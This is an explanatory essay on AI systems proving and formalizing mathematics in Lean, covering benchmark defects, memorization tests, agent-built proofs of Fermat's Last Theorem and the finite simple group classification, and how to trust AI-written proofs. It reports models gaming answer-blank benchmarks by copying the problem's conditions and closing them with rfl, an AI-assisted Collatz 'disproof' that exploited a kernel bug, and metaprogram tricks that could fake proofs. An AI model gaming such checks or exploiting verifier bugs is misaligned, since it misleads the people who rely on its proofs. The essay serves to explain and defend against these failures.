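MAESTRO still found two false statements in the version of PutnamBench that Li and colleagues used. (Aleph had proved all 672, so the two systems must have worked from different versions.) One was the statement of a 2017 problem about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The task is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The formal statement contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, which is a whole number if the sum converges, and Mathlib assigns 0 to a sum that diverges. Half of f(1)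 is rational in both cases, so the theorem as written is false.

FATE-X has a higher rate of errors. MAESTRO disproved six of the benchmark's 100 statements, so the highest valid score on that version is 94. MAESTRO proved 91, leaving only three problems undecided.

False statements in a benchmark lower scores, and statements that are too weak raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In ProofNet, where many of the faulty statements were too easy, scores fell after correction. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a benchmark with an ordinary-looking total may still be flawed.

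The same audit covered 13 versions of five benchmarks and produced machine-checked evidence of 398 defects. Half of these were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and the versions overlap heavily, so the total is a poor guide to how common errors are elsewhere. The number of versions is also a problem, because at least five variants of miniF2F are in wide use and papers often do not specify which one they used.

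### Statements that contain the answer

In the 1962 Olympiad problem, contestants had to find all values of x that satisfy an inequality. The miniF2F statement includes the answer, which is an interval. It is also weaker than the original, because it doesn't require a proof that every number in the interval satisfies the inequality.

In *Discover and Prove*, Liu and colleagues had Lean experts rewrite such problems with the answer left blank. Their version of this one is:

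```lean
noncomputable abbrev imo_1962_p2_solution : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem imo_1962_p2 :
    {x : ℝ | 0 ≤ 3 - x ∧ 0 ≤ x + 1 ∧
      0 ≤ Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1) ∧
      Real.sqrt (Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) > 1 / 2}
    = imo_1962_p2_solution := by sorry
```

The system must replace the first `sorry` with a set of numbers and the second with a proof that it is exactly the set of solutions. (Their English wording of the problem has an extra square root around the left-hand side, missing from the miniF2F statement, so the correct interval ends at 1 − √127/32.)

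A system can exploit this format by filling the first blank with "the set of all x that satisfy the inequality" and proving the theorem by `rfl`, since the two sides are now identical. Lean accepts the proof, although it doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues often saw models copy the problem's conditions this way, and they removed such proofs by hand.

They compared three arrangements, each with 32 attempts per problem. The totals include problems that never asked for an answer.

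| Arrangement | miniF2F test (of 244) | PutnamBench (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 receives the answer | 215 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B finds the answer, then Goedel-Prover-V2 proves it | 201 | 36 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 has to fill both blanks | 57 | 23 |

A specialised prover working alone relied heavily on having the answer in the problem statement. Adding a general-purpose model to find the answer recovered most of the performance lost when it was withheld. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found all 197 answers in miniF2F and 293 of the 340 in PutnamBench, but the combined system proved only 19 of the 340 PutnamBench problems. On FIMO, a set of harder Olympiad problems, it found 43 of 70 answers, so including the answer in the statement would remove a larger part of the task there. Both models date from August 2025, and newer models may well lose less when the answer is withheld.

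### Remembering and reasoning

The model may also have scored perfectly on miniF2F's answers because it had seen them in training. The problems and many of their solutions are online, and Liu and colleagues could not check the training data of either model. A proof that Lean accepts is correct even if the model memorized it, but a memorized proof is poor evidence that the model can handle new mathematics.

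*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested this by removing familiar names from 68 theorems in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms, much like the earlier worked example about `plus`. Software replaced characters in the names of definitions, operators and theorems with random ones but kept the logic the same, so `plus` might become something like `q7Xv`.

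The six noise levels ranged from λ = 0 (the original names) to λ = 1 (completely random names). The probability of replacing each character was λ^2.5, or about 2% at λ = 0.2 and 57% at λ = 0.8. Each model received the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, and tried every theorem five times at each level without feedback from Lean.

For each model's accuracy, the table gives the p-value, which is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the names made no difference.

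| Model | Released | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.0001 |

Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all five models took significantly longer to answer. The study did not establish a drop in accuracy for the other three, which are reasoning models, but Li goes too far in concluding that they kept the same accuracy without the names. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086, for example, does not rule out a drop. The slower answers suggest that familiar names helped every model, even where a model could manage without them. The renamed theorems also kept the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise, although Li saw no mention of it from any model.

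*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents a benchmark of 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields, 298 of them with Lean statements. For 30 problems, experts wrote a second version that looks different but relies on the same ideas.

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original wording and none only in the reworded version. For DeepSeek-R1 the counts were four and none, and for GPT-5.4 two and one. Many of the other models had four and two. These counts are very small. If the two versions were equally hard, a six-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as four to two about 69% of the time.

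The reworded problems may also be harder. In one original, the solver must prove that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The reworded version replaces the weighted averages with the smallest convex set containing the three points. The solver now also needs the theorem that the two sets are equal, and could fail because of that extra step.

MathAdv gives better evidence that skill varies by subject and that Lean itself was an obstacle. Goedel-Prover-V2 had the highest score in the main table, 21.9%. GPT-5.4 proved 10.6% of the theorems in Lean but answered 64.2% of the related questions that asked only for a result. Every system failed on every topology problem, including GPT-5.4 in Codex. (The percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 320, not 298, so the true success rates on the formalized problems may be slightly higher.)

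The low scores also come from older models. Most of the specialised provers in MathAdv date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Neither study tested the models behind the top results of late 2026.

For newer models, the best evidence against memorization comes from new problems. Li and colleagues ran MAESTRO on arXivLean without web access. One theorem, a recent result by Frankl and Wang, limits the size of a family of sets in which every three members share at least t elements. The published proof uses two earlier theorems that Mathlib lacks. MAESTRO found two proofs, neither of which resembles the published one. The proof it found with Claude Opus 5 counts elements in initial segments of the underlying set, and the one it found with Claude Fable 5 compresses the family and bounds it level by level.

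First Proof, a test in ordinary language, goes further by using research problems whose solutions the contributors have kept unpublished. Jiang and colleagues report that in October 2026 GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems with one call per problem, and the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine. Referees judged the proofs and could pass those with small errors. The models cannot have achieved these results by remembering published solutions, though they may still have adapted known methods, as mathematicians do.

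### Proving what someone else has chosen

The harder benchmarks now test parts of research beyond filling in the details of a plan, such as finding an approach and building the tools for it. On the FATE-X problem about Hilbert's fourteenth problem, MAESTRO first chose a plane curve that did not work. After two lemmas failed, it traced the trouble to that choice, discarded 22 lemmas that depended on the curve, including 19 it had already proved, and finished the proof with a simpler curve 1.4 hours later. In *AutoformBench*, 73% of GPT-6 Astra's 281 accepted solutions introduced new definitions, and 94% of the code that the proofs relied on was in supporting material outside the main proofs. Versions that leave the answer blank also test a limited kind of conjecture.

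A person has already chosen each benchmark problem, and usually knows that it has a solution. Under the Lean leaderboard's guidelines, problems should be hard but usually not open, and preferably have a published informal solution. This makes the benchmark easier to check. It also gives the system information that a researcher often lacks, because a listed statement is probably true and somebody has probably proved it. A researcher may spend months on a conjecture that is false, or that nobody can yet prove, and has to decide when to give up and what to try instead. A high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a system could have chosen the difficult statements it proved.

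## Can AI translate existing human proofs into Lean?

Teams of AI agents have translated two famously long proofs into Lean, each in less than a month. This differs from solving a benchmark problem because a research paper relies on many earlier papers, and the agents must also formalize any results it uses from them that Mathlib lacks.

People spent about 20 work-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In September 2025, Math, Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, using an AI system that needed human help when it got stuck. In March 2026, the company finished formalizing the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Far larger formalizations followed in August and October.

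### From a paper to a plan

Formalizers usually begin with a blueprint, a plan that divides the proof into definitions and lemmas and records what each lemma depends on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. The blueprint for its first phase is 86 pages long.

*Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) describes a smaller project. The researchers started with an ordinary-language proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but formalizing a human proof would take much the same steps. They gave the proof to Codex, which identified the main results it relied on and wrote a Lean outline. One of those results seemed to come from a 1967 construction by Yuri Matiyasevich. Codex traced it back to a 1955 theorem and judged that formalizing the whole derivation from there would take a disproportionate amount of code. Planning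 involves many such decisions, because a formalizer needs each cited result but can prove it a different way. Once the proof was complete, Codex checked for leftover `sorry`s and extra axioms and removed redundant arguments, leaving about 28,000 lines of Lean.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that larger projects also fail because statements drift from their intended meaning, agents lose track of earlier work, and a repair in one place breaks something far away. Their system keeps the plan in a single Lean file that all the agents share, and separate agents build, audit, prove and repair it.

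Many agents can work at once because, as in the outlines described earlier, a proof can cite lemmas that still contain `sorry`. In this toy example, the second proof is finished even if nobody has started on the first:

```lean
-- Another agent is proving this one in a separate file.
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := sorry

theorem odd_successor (n : ℕ) : (n * (n + 1) + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
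  have h := even_product n
  omega
```

Software merges the pieces by inserting the other agent's proof, then has Lean check everything together. Without this final check, the proofs could be circular, with each agent using the other's theorem to prove its own, and Lean would still accept each file separately.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to formalize it, and the agents finished in 11 days.

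The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Fermat proved the case n = 4, so only odd prime exponents p remain. The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. These numbers define a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
2. Points on this curve can be added together. The points that give zero when added to themselves p times have symmetries, which mathematicians record in an object called a representation. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that this representation does not break into smaller ones.
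3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then shows that the representation also comes from a modular form of a very simple kind, with weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so neither does the solution.

Each of these steps depends on a large body of theory, most of which Mathlib lacked. Buzzard points out in his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) that the agents' version of Mazur's argument works only for p ≥ 17. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller primes.

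Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had developed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory at Columbia, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement has a card that describes it in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. An agent picks an open card and either proves its statement or splits the card into smaller ones for other agents.

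Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a case from the last evening of the project, when an agent had approved a lemma that in effect cancelled a multiplication by r: if r × f(x) = r × g(x) for every x, then f and g are the same map. This works for ordinary numbers when r is not zero. But the values here are points on a geometric object that has a non-zero point P with r × P = 0, so f and f + P are different maps that agree after multiplication by r. Another agent objected, and the first rechecked its argument and admitted the mistake.

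The agents also changed their approach when they got stuck. On the fifth day, one of them was trying to classify structures called line bundles on a shape made of two lines glued at several points, and its geometric method was failing. It then recalled a theorem of John Milnor that reduces the problem to algebra. The bundle is trivial on each line, so the only choice left is a non-zero scaling factor at each gluing point. That morning, the agents had allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself, and Anthropic did not independently check the mathematics in them, so they are better as illustrations than as a measure of how well the agents usually reasoned.

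People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents built on existing human work, including the published proof, Mathlib, and 106 files that they adapted from Buzzard's project and the earlier formalization for smaller primes.

Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formalization from March 2026 in which a person set the strategy and checked the definitions. The project took 10 days, 229 human prompts and about $6,300, and produced 10,445 lines. The Fermat agents wrote more than a thousand times as much code in about the same time.

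Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, but it had checked each card only against the statements of the cards below it. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 cards, confirmed that no argument was circular, and built the whole proof as one Lean project. Two independent tools then accepted the proof. It has about 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and the agents produced about six billion tokens to write it.

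### A repeat with 1,000 agents

Three months later Anthropic tried again without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

One lead agent divided the problem into parts and assigned them to 999 helpers. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access, and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Finished proofs went into a common code repository, where a grading program checked them.

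The agents started with the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions these use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The milestones settled much of the plan in advance. The experiment therefore shows that general tools are enough to coordinate a very large team, but it provides less evidence about whether the team could have planned the proof from a paper. The newer model and the head start may also explain part of the saving, since Anthropic changed several things at once.

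### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks for all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

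Proving that no group is missing from the list is harder than constructing the groups on it. Höhn had already constructed eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026). In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalized the complete theorem in 24 days and 43.1 million lines, as it describes in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

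People did more of the planning here than in the Fermat project. The initial blueprint, published online in Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, draws on 139 papers and books. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), engineers and mathematicians divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks before the agents started. Lead agents then split up the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. When an agent needed a result that nobody had proved yet, it assigned the proof to another agent. The agents wrote code so fast that Lean's rechecking held them up, and the engineers had to build a system to store and share the results of earlier checks.

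### An error from 1986

The agents found many mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy, and the most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines an unbalanced group in terms of normal subgroups. A subgroup of a group G is normal if conjugation by any element of G maps it to itself. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G that has an odd number of elements, and let C(t) be the set of elements of G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if it has an element t that is its own inverse and for which O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

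The alternating group A₇, which consists of the even permutations of seven objects, is an example of an unbalanced group. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The two ways of cycling 5, 6 and 7 commute with t, and together with the identity they form a normal subgroup of C(t). So O(C(t)) has at least three elements. But A₇ is simple and has an even number of elements, so O(A₇) contains only the identity and cannot contain O(C(t)).

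The Unbalanced Group Theorem identifies which groups can be unbalanced, and the classification depends on it. The agents were following a 1986 proof by John Walter, which assumed that applying a certain operation to a group in a chosen family always produces a group in that family. They found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), for which the operation produces a group explicitly excluded from the family.

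Switching to a later proof of the theorem would have added many new dependencies. Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who worked on the original classification. According to 虎嗅网, the mathematicians devised a new route based on a theory Solomon proposed in 1976, and Axiom's system then proved a new result that the route required. 虎嗅网 also calls the AI a research collaborator that discovers theorems. That description fits the proof better than the plan, because the article itself credits people with the central idea.

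The case also illustrates the distinction in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) between proving a theorem in Lean and faithfully translating a paper's proof of it. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true and now has a Lean proof, but Walter's argument for it was wrong. If the agents had repaired the gap without reporting it, readers of the finished code might never have learned of it. Formalization exposes errors in the literature only if someone records where the Lean proof had to depart from the original.

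### What the translations show

Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the Fermat formalization. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and as far as he can tell the agents faithfully followed the early literature. But he is excited by what the project shows about autoformalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they should soon be able to formalize new research as mathematicians write it. That would make refereeing less painful and reveal papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly proved.

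The classification partly supports this prediction, because translating it revealed a flawed argument in a published proof that had stood for 40 years. The translation was therefore more valuable mathematically than the Fermat project, even though both confirmed theorems that experts already believed.

Both projects show that agents can pursue one goal for weeks, divide it sensibly, notice false lemmas and solve many local problems on their own, all of which are useful skills in research. But people had chosen the theorems, and the main ideas and the order in which to use them came from the literature. When Walter's proof failed and the literature no longer offered a convenient route, Axiom turned to human experts.

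### Should AI formalize everything now?

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts support large-scale formalization with AI, but disagree with some enthusiasts who want to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They argue that code nobody uses is worth little. When a theorem is not in serious doubt, they see the value of formalizing it in what people can do with the result, such as generalizing it, connecting it to other fields or finding better definitions.

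Avigad and colleagues' main example is sphere packing. A team of mathematicians was already formalizing the eight-dimensional case when Math, Inc. presented an AI-generated proof in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the generated code, but found it more trouble than it was worth and discarded it. They continued with their own version, with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They conclude that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", because they fear that bulk projects could discourage careful work and make later attempts harder.

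Claude's own assessment of the Fermat code gives them support. When Anthropic asked what would keep it out of Mathlib, Claude listed several defects:

- Roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- The major theorems, including Ribet's and Mazur's, are restricted versions that cover only what Fermat's Last Theorem needs. A mathematician who wanted the general theorem would have to start again.
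- Moving to a slightly newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

Human review would be a bottleneck even if the code were better. According to Claude, Mathlib already had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026, and it requires contributors to understand everything an AI writes for them.

Supporters of rapid formalization answer that mathematicians need much larger libraries soon, because AI now produces proofs faster than people can check them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published in November, describes a formal version of a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. A new proof in this field may cite a long chain of earlier theorems, and nobody can formalize it quickly until those theorems are in Lean. Axiom's version has about 16 million lines and links each Lean declaration to the passage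 it came from. The company says it designed the code for reuse, unlike its work on the classification, which aimed at a single theorem.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about refereeing and suggests that formalization may not always require a large budget. In a small experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

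The two sides disagree more about what a formalization is for than about AI. Error checking needs only a correct proof and a record of the problems found, so even ugly code can be worth producing, as with the classification. Avigad and colleagues have a stronger case about libraries. AI agents may not need readable names or comments, but like people they need general theorems and definitions that stay compatible when Lean changes. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", citing the many layers of the Fermat proof. That proof shows agents reusing their own work within one project. The Stacks formalization will be a better test if mathematicians and agents outside Axiom start to import it.

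## When can an AI-written Lean proof be trusted?

Before mathematicians build on an AI-written proof, someone must check that it proves what its authors claim. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard rejects both the common view that a paper with Lean code must be correct and the equally common view that a Lean check means little because the kernel has had bugs and AI systems exploit loopholes. He recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one.

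| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? | A person who knows Lean and the subject, perhaps with help from AI reviewers |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A program called comparator, once a trusted person has supplied the statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independently written proof checkers |

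### Does the statement match the theorem?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Under a different name, it reads roughly as follows:

```lean
def FalseFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles this code because the code only defines the statement without proving it. Someone trying to write a proof would discover the mistake, and a prover that also looks for disproofs, such as AlphaProof, would disprove the statement at once.

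A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose the author remembers to exclude zero but puts the exponent in the wrong place:

```lean
def WeakFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → ∃ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem rules out every exponent from 3 upwards. This version only requires that, for any a, b and c, at least one such exponent fails, which is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c(a³ + b³) = c⁴. The equation therefore fails for either n = 3 or n = 4. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might think that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved in a few lines.

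A mathematician who reads Lean would notice either mistake quickly, because both statements use only familiar symbols. But many research theorems involve objects that Mathlib does not yet define. The author has to define them before stating the theorem, and Mathlib's reviewers have not read those definitions. Buzzard cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

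Axiom's classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. Its final statement is short, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

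He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom's agents had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably have been missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries, because "every finite simple group is on the list" would be true even if it did.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main theorem, which a reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily miss. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive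 achievement in its own right and points out that OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem. He has the impression that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations.

Even when the statement is right, a valid Lean proof may not confirm the written argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns solutions to the equations of fluid flow that become infinite in a finite time, has a Lean version and a written version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

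Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. An expert may still be able to work out what a particular theorem means.

AI reviewers can help with this test. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files, all written by AI. Six proof checkers accepted every file. AI agents then compared each sentence on the site about these files with the Lean statements and definitions, and found thirteen that claimed more than the code proved. They listed another twenty possible problems for later. In most of those, the code proved something about its own definition of an object,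 while the web page described the real object.

### Does the code compile?

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the project until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

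He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. This is a sensible precaution because compiling a Lean file also runs programs inside it, such as tactics. Lean users call these programs metaprograms, and a hostile one could delete the user's files or interfere with Lean itself.

Whether code compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, one having stopped at version 4.33.0 and the other at 4.35.0. Only one of the site's 25 published sets of instructions for checking its files specified which version to use. Until the repairs, a reader who followed the instructions with the latest Lean would have seen errors. The repairs did not change any of the theorems.

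### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to Lean's reference manual, these marks are enough for everyday work, but they can appear even if an earlier lemma contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps, as well as any use of native evaluation, in which Lean runs a compiled program and accepts the answer. Proofs that use native evaluation rely on the compiler as well as the kernel, and external checkers cannot verify them.

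The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A metaprogram could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or change the notation so that a familiar formula means something else. lean4checker can catch the first trick by rerunning the stored proofs through the kernel, but an attacker could also corrupt the files that store them.

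Check marks have misled users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The security company found the bug responsible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a function that handles pieces of text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

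For proofs that might be malicious, Lean's manual recommends comparator. The person who wants the proof first writes a challenge file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem it could be:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

The AI system supplies a separate solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works as follows.

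1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, so that any metaprograms run there.
2. It exports the finished statements and proof terms as plain data and examines them outside the sandbox.
3. It confirms that the theorem is identical in both files, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which are normally Lean's three standard ones.
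5. It runs the chosen kernels on the exported proof, and all of them must accept it.

The reviewer can therefore ignore most of the code. The solution may contain millions of lines of lemmas, but only the challenge file and its imports determine what the theorem means.

Comparator cannot check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. If someone put `WeakFermat` in the challenge file, comparator would accept a valid proof of it. The Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder of comparator challenges, but the theorem in it is only the corollary. The manual also lists some technical assumptions: comparator's code is correct, its sandbox is secure, and no single bug affects all the checkers.

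### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. But the proof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on an error in the kernel.

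The error was in the code for nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For some unusual nested definitions, the kernel failed to check part of the input. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan showed that the error could be used to prove `False`. Anything follows from `False`, so the error was not specific to the Collatz conjecture and could also have produced a "proof" that the conjecture is true.

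Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel missed, but the version that accepted the false proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had already fixed. The proof therefore got past both programs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Having several checkers helps less if they share code or ideas.

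De Moura's team published a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and added tests for the exploit. The Collatz case was one of several such cases that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a different kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use it only from a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI system to find more errors in the kernel. According to a later release note in The Lean Language Reference, some of the bugs fixed in that release could still be exploited after a proof was exported, so they could affect comparator too.

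### How much should be in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz bug points to a weakness in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he criticises two features of that design.

First, Lean stores complete proofs. Isabelle follows an older design known as LCF, in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's inference rules can create. Since the kernel checks each step as it happens, the program can keep the theorem and discard the proof. Lean's developers keep the proof term so that another program can check it later. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had missed the Collatz error too. He considers storing proofs a constant burden for the sake of a backup that failed when it was needed.

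Paulson also objects that Lean's kernel does too much, because nested inductive types and the rules for using them are built into it. Isabelle offers recursive types and functions too, but its developers construct them outside the kernel from a few basic principles. This work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make the system accept a false theorem. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own, and he recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

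De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, does not mention Paulson but defends stored proofs. Because a proof term is plain data, a kernel can check it in a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced it. De Moura also rejects a proposal to restrict metaprogramming to stop users from sending faulty definitions to the kernel. An attacker could bypass the restriction by editing the stored files or the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad input. As for independent checkers, the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and users who keep both up to date are much better protected.

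De Moura has the better argument about stored proofs. He reports that nanoda caught all the additional errors that Selsam found. Paulson had said this kind of evidence was missing, though these errors came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof someone had believed. Isolation also matters more for AI-written proofs than for trusted colleagues' work. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who cuts corners in a verification project and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. He thought that designing a proof assistant to guard against such a person "smacks of paranoia". Four years later, Lean's manual recommends this kind of protection for any unreviewed AI proof.

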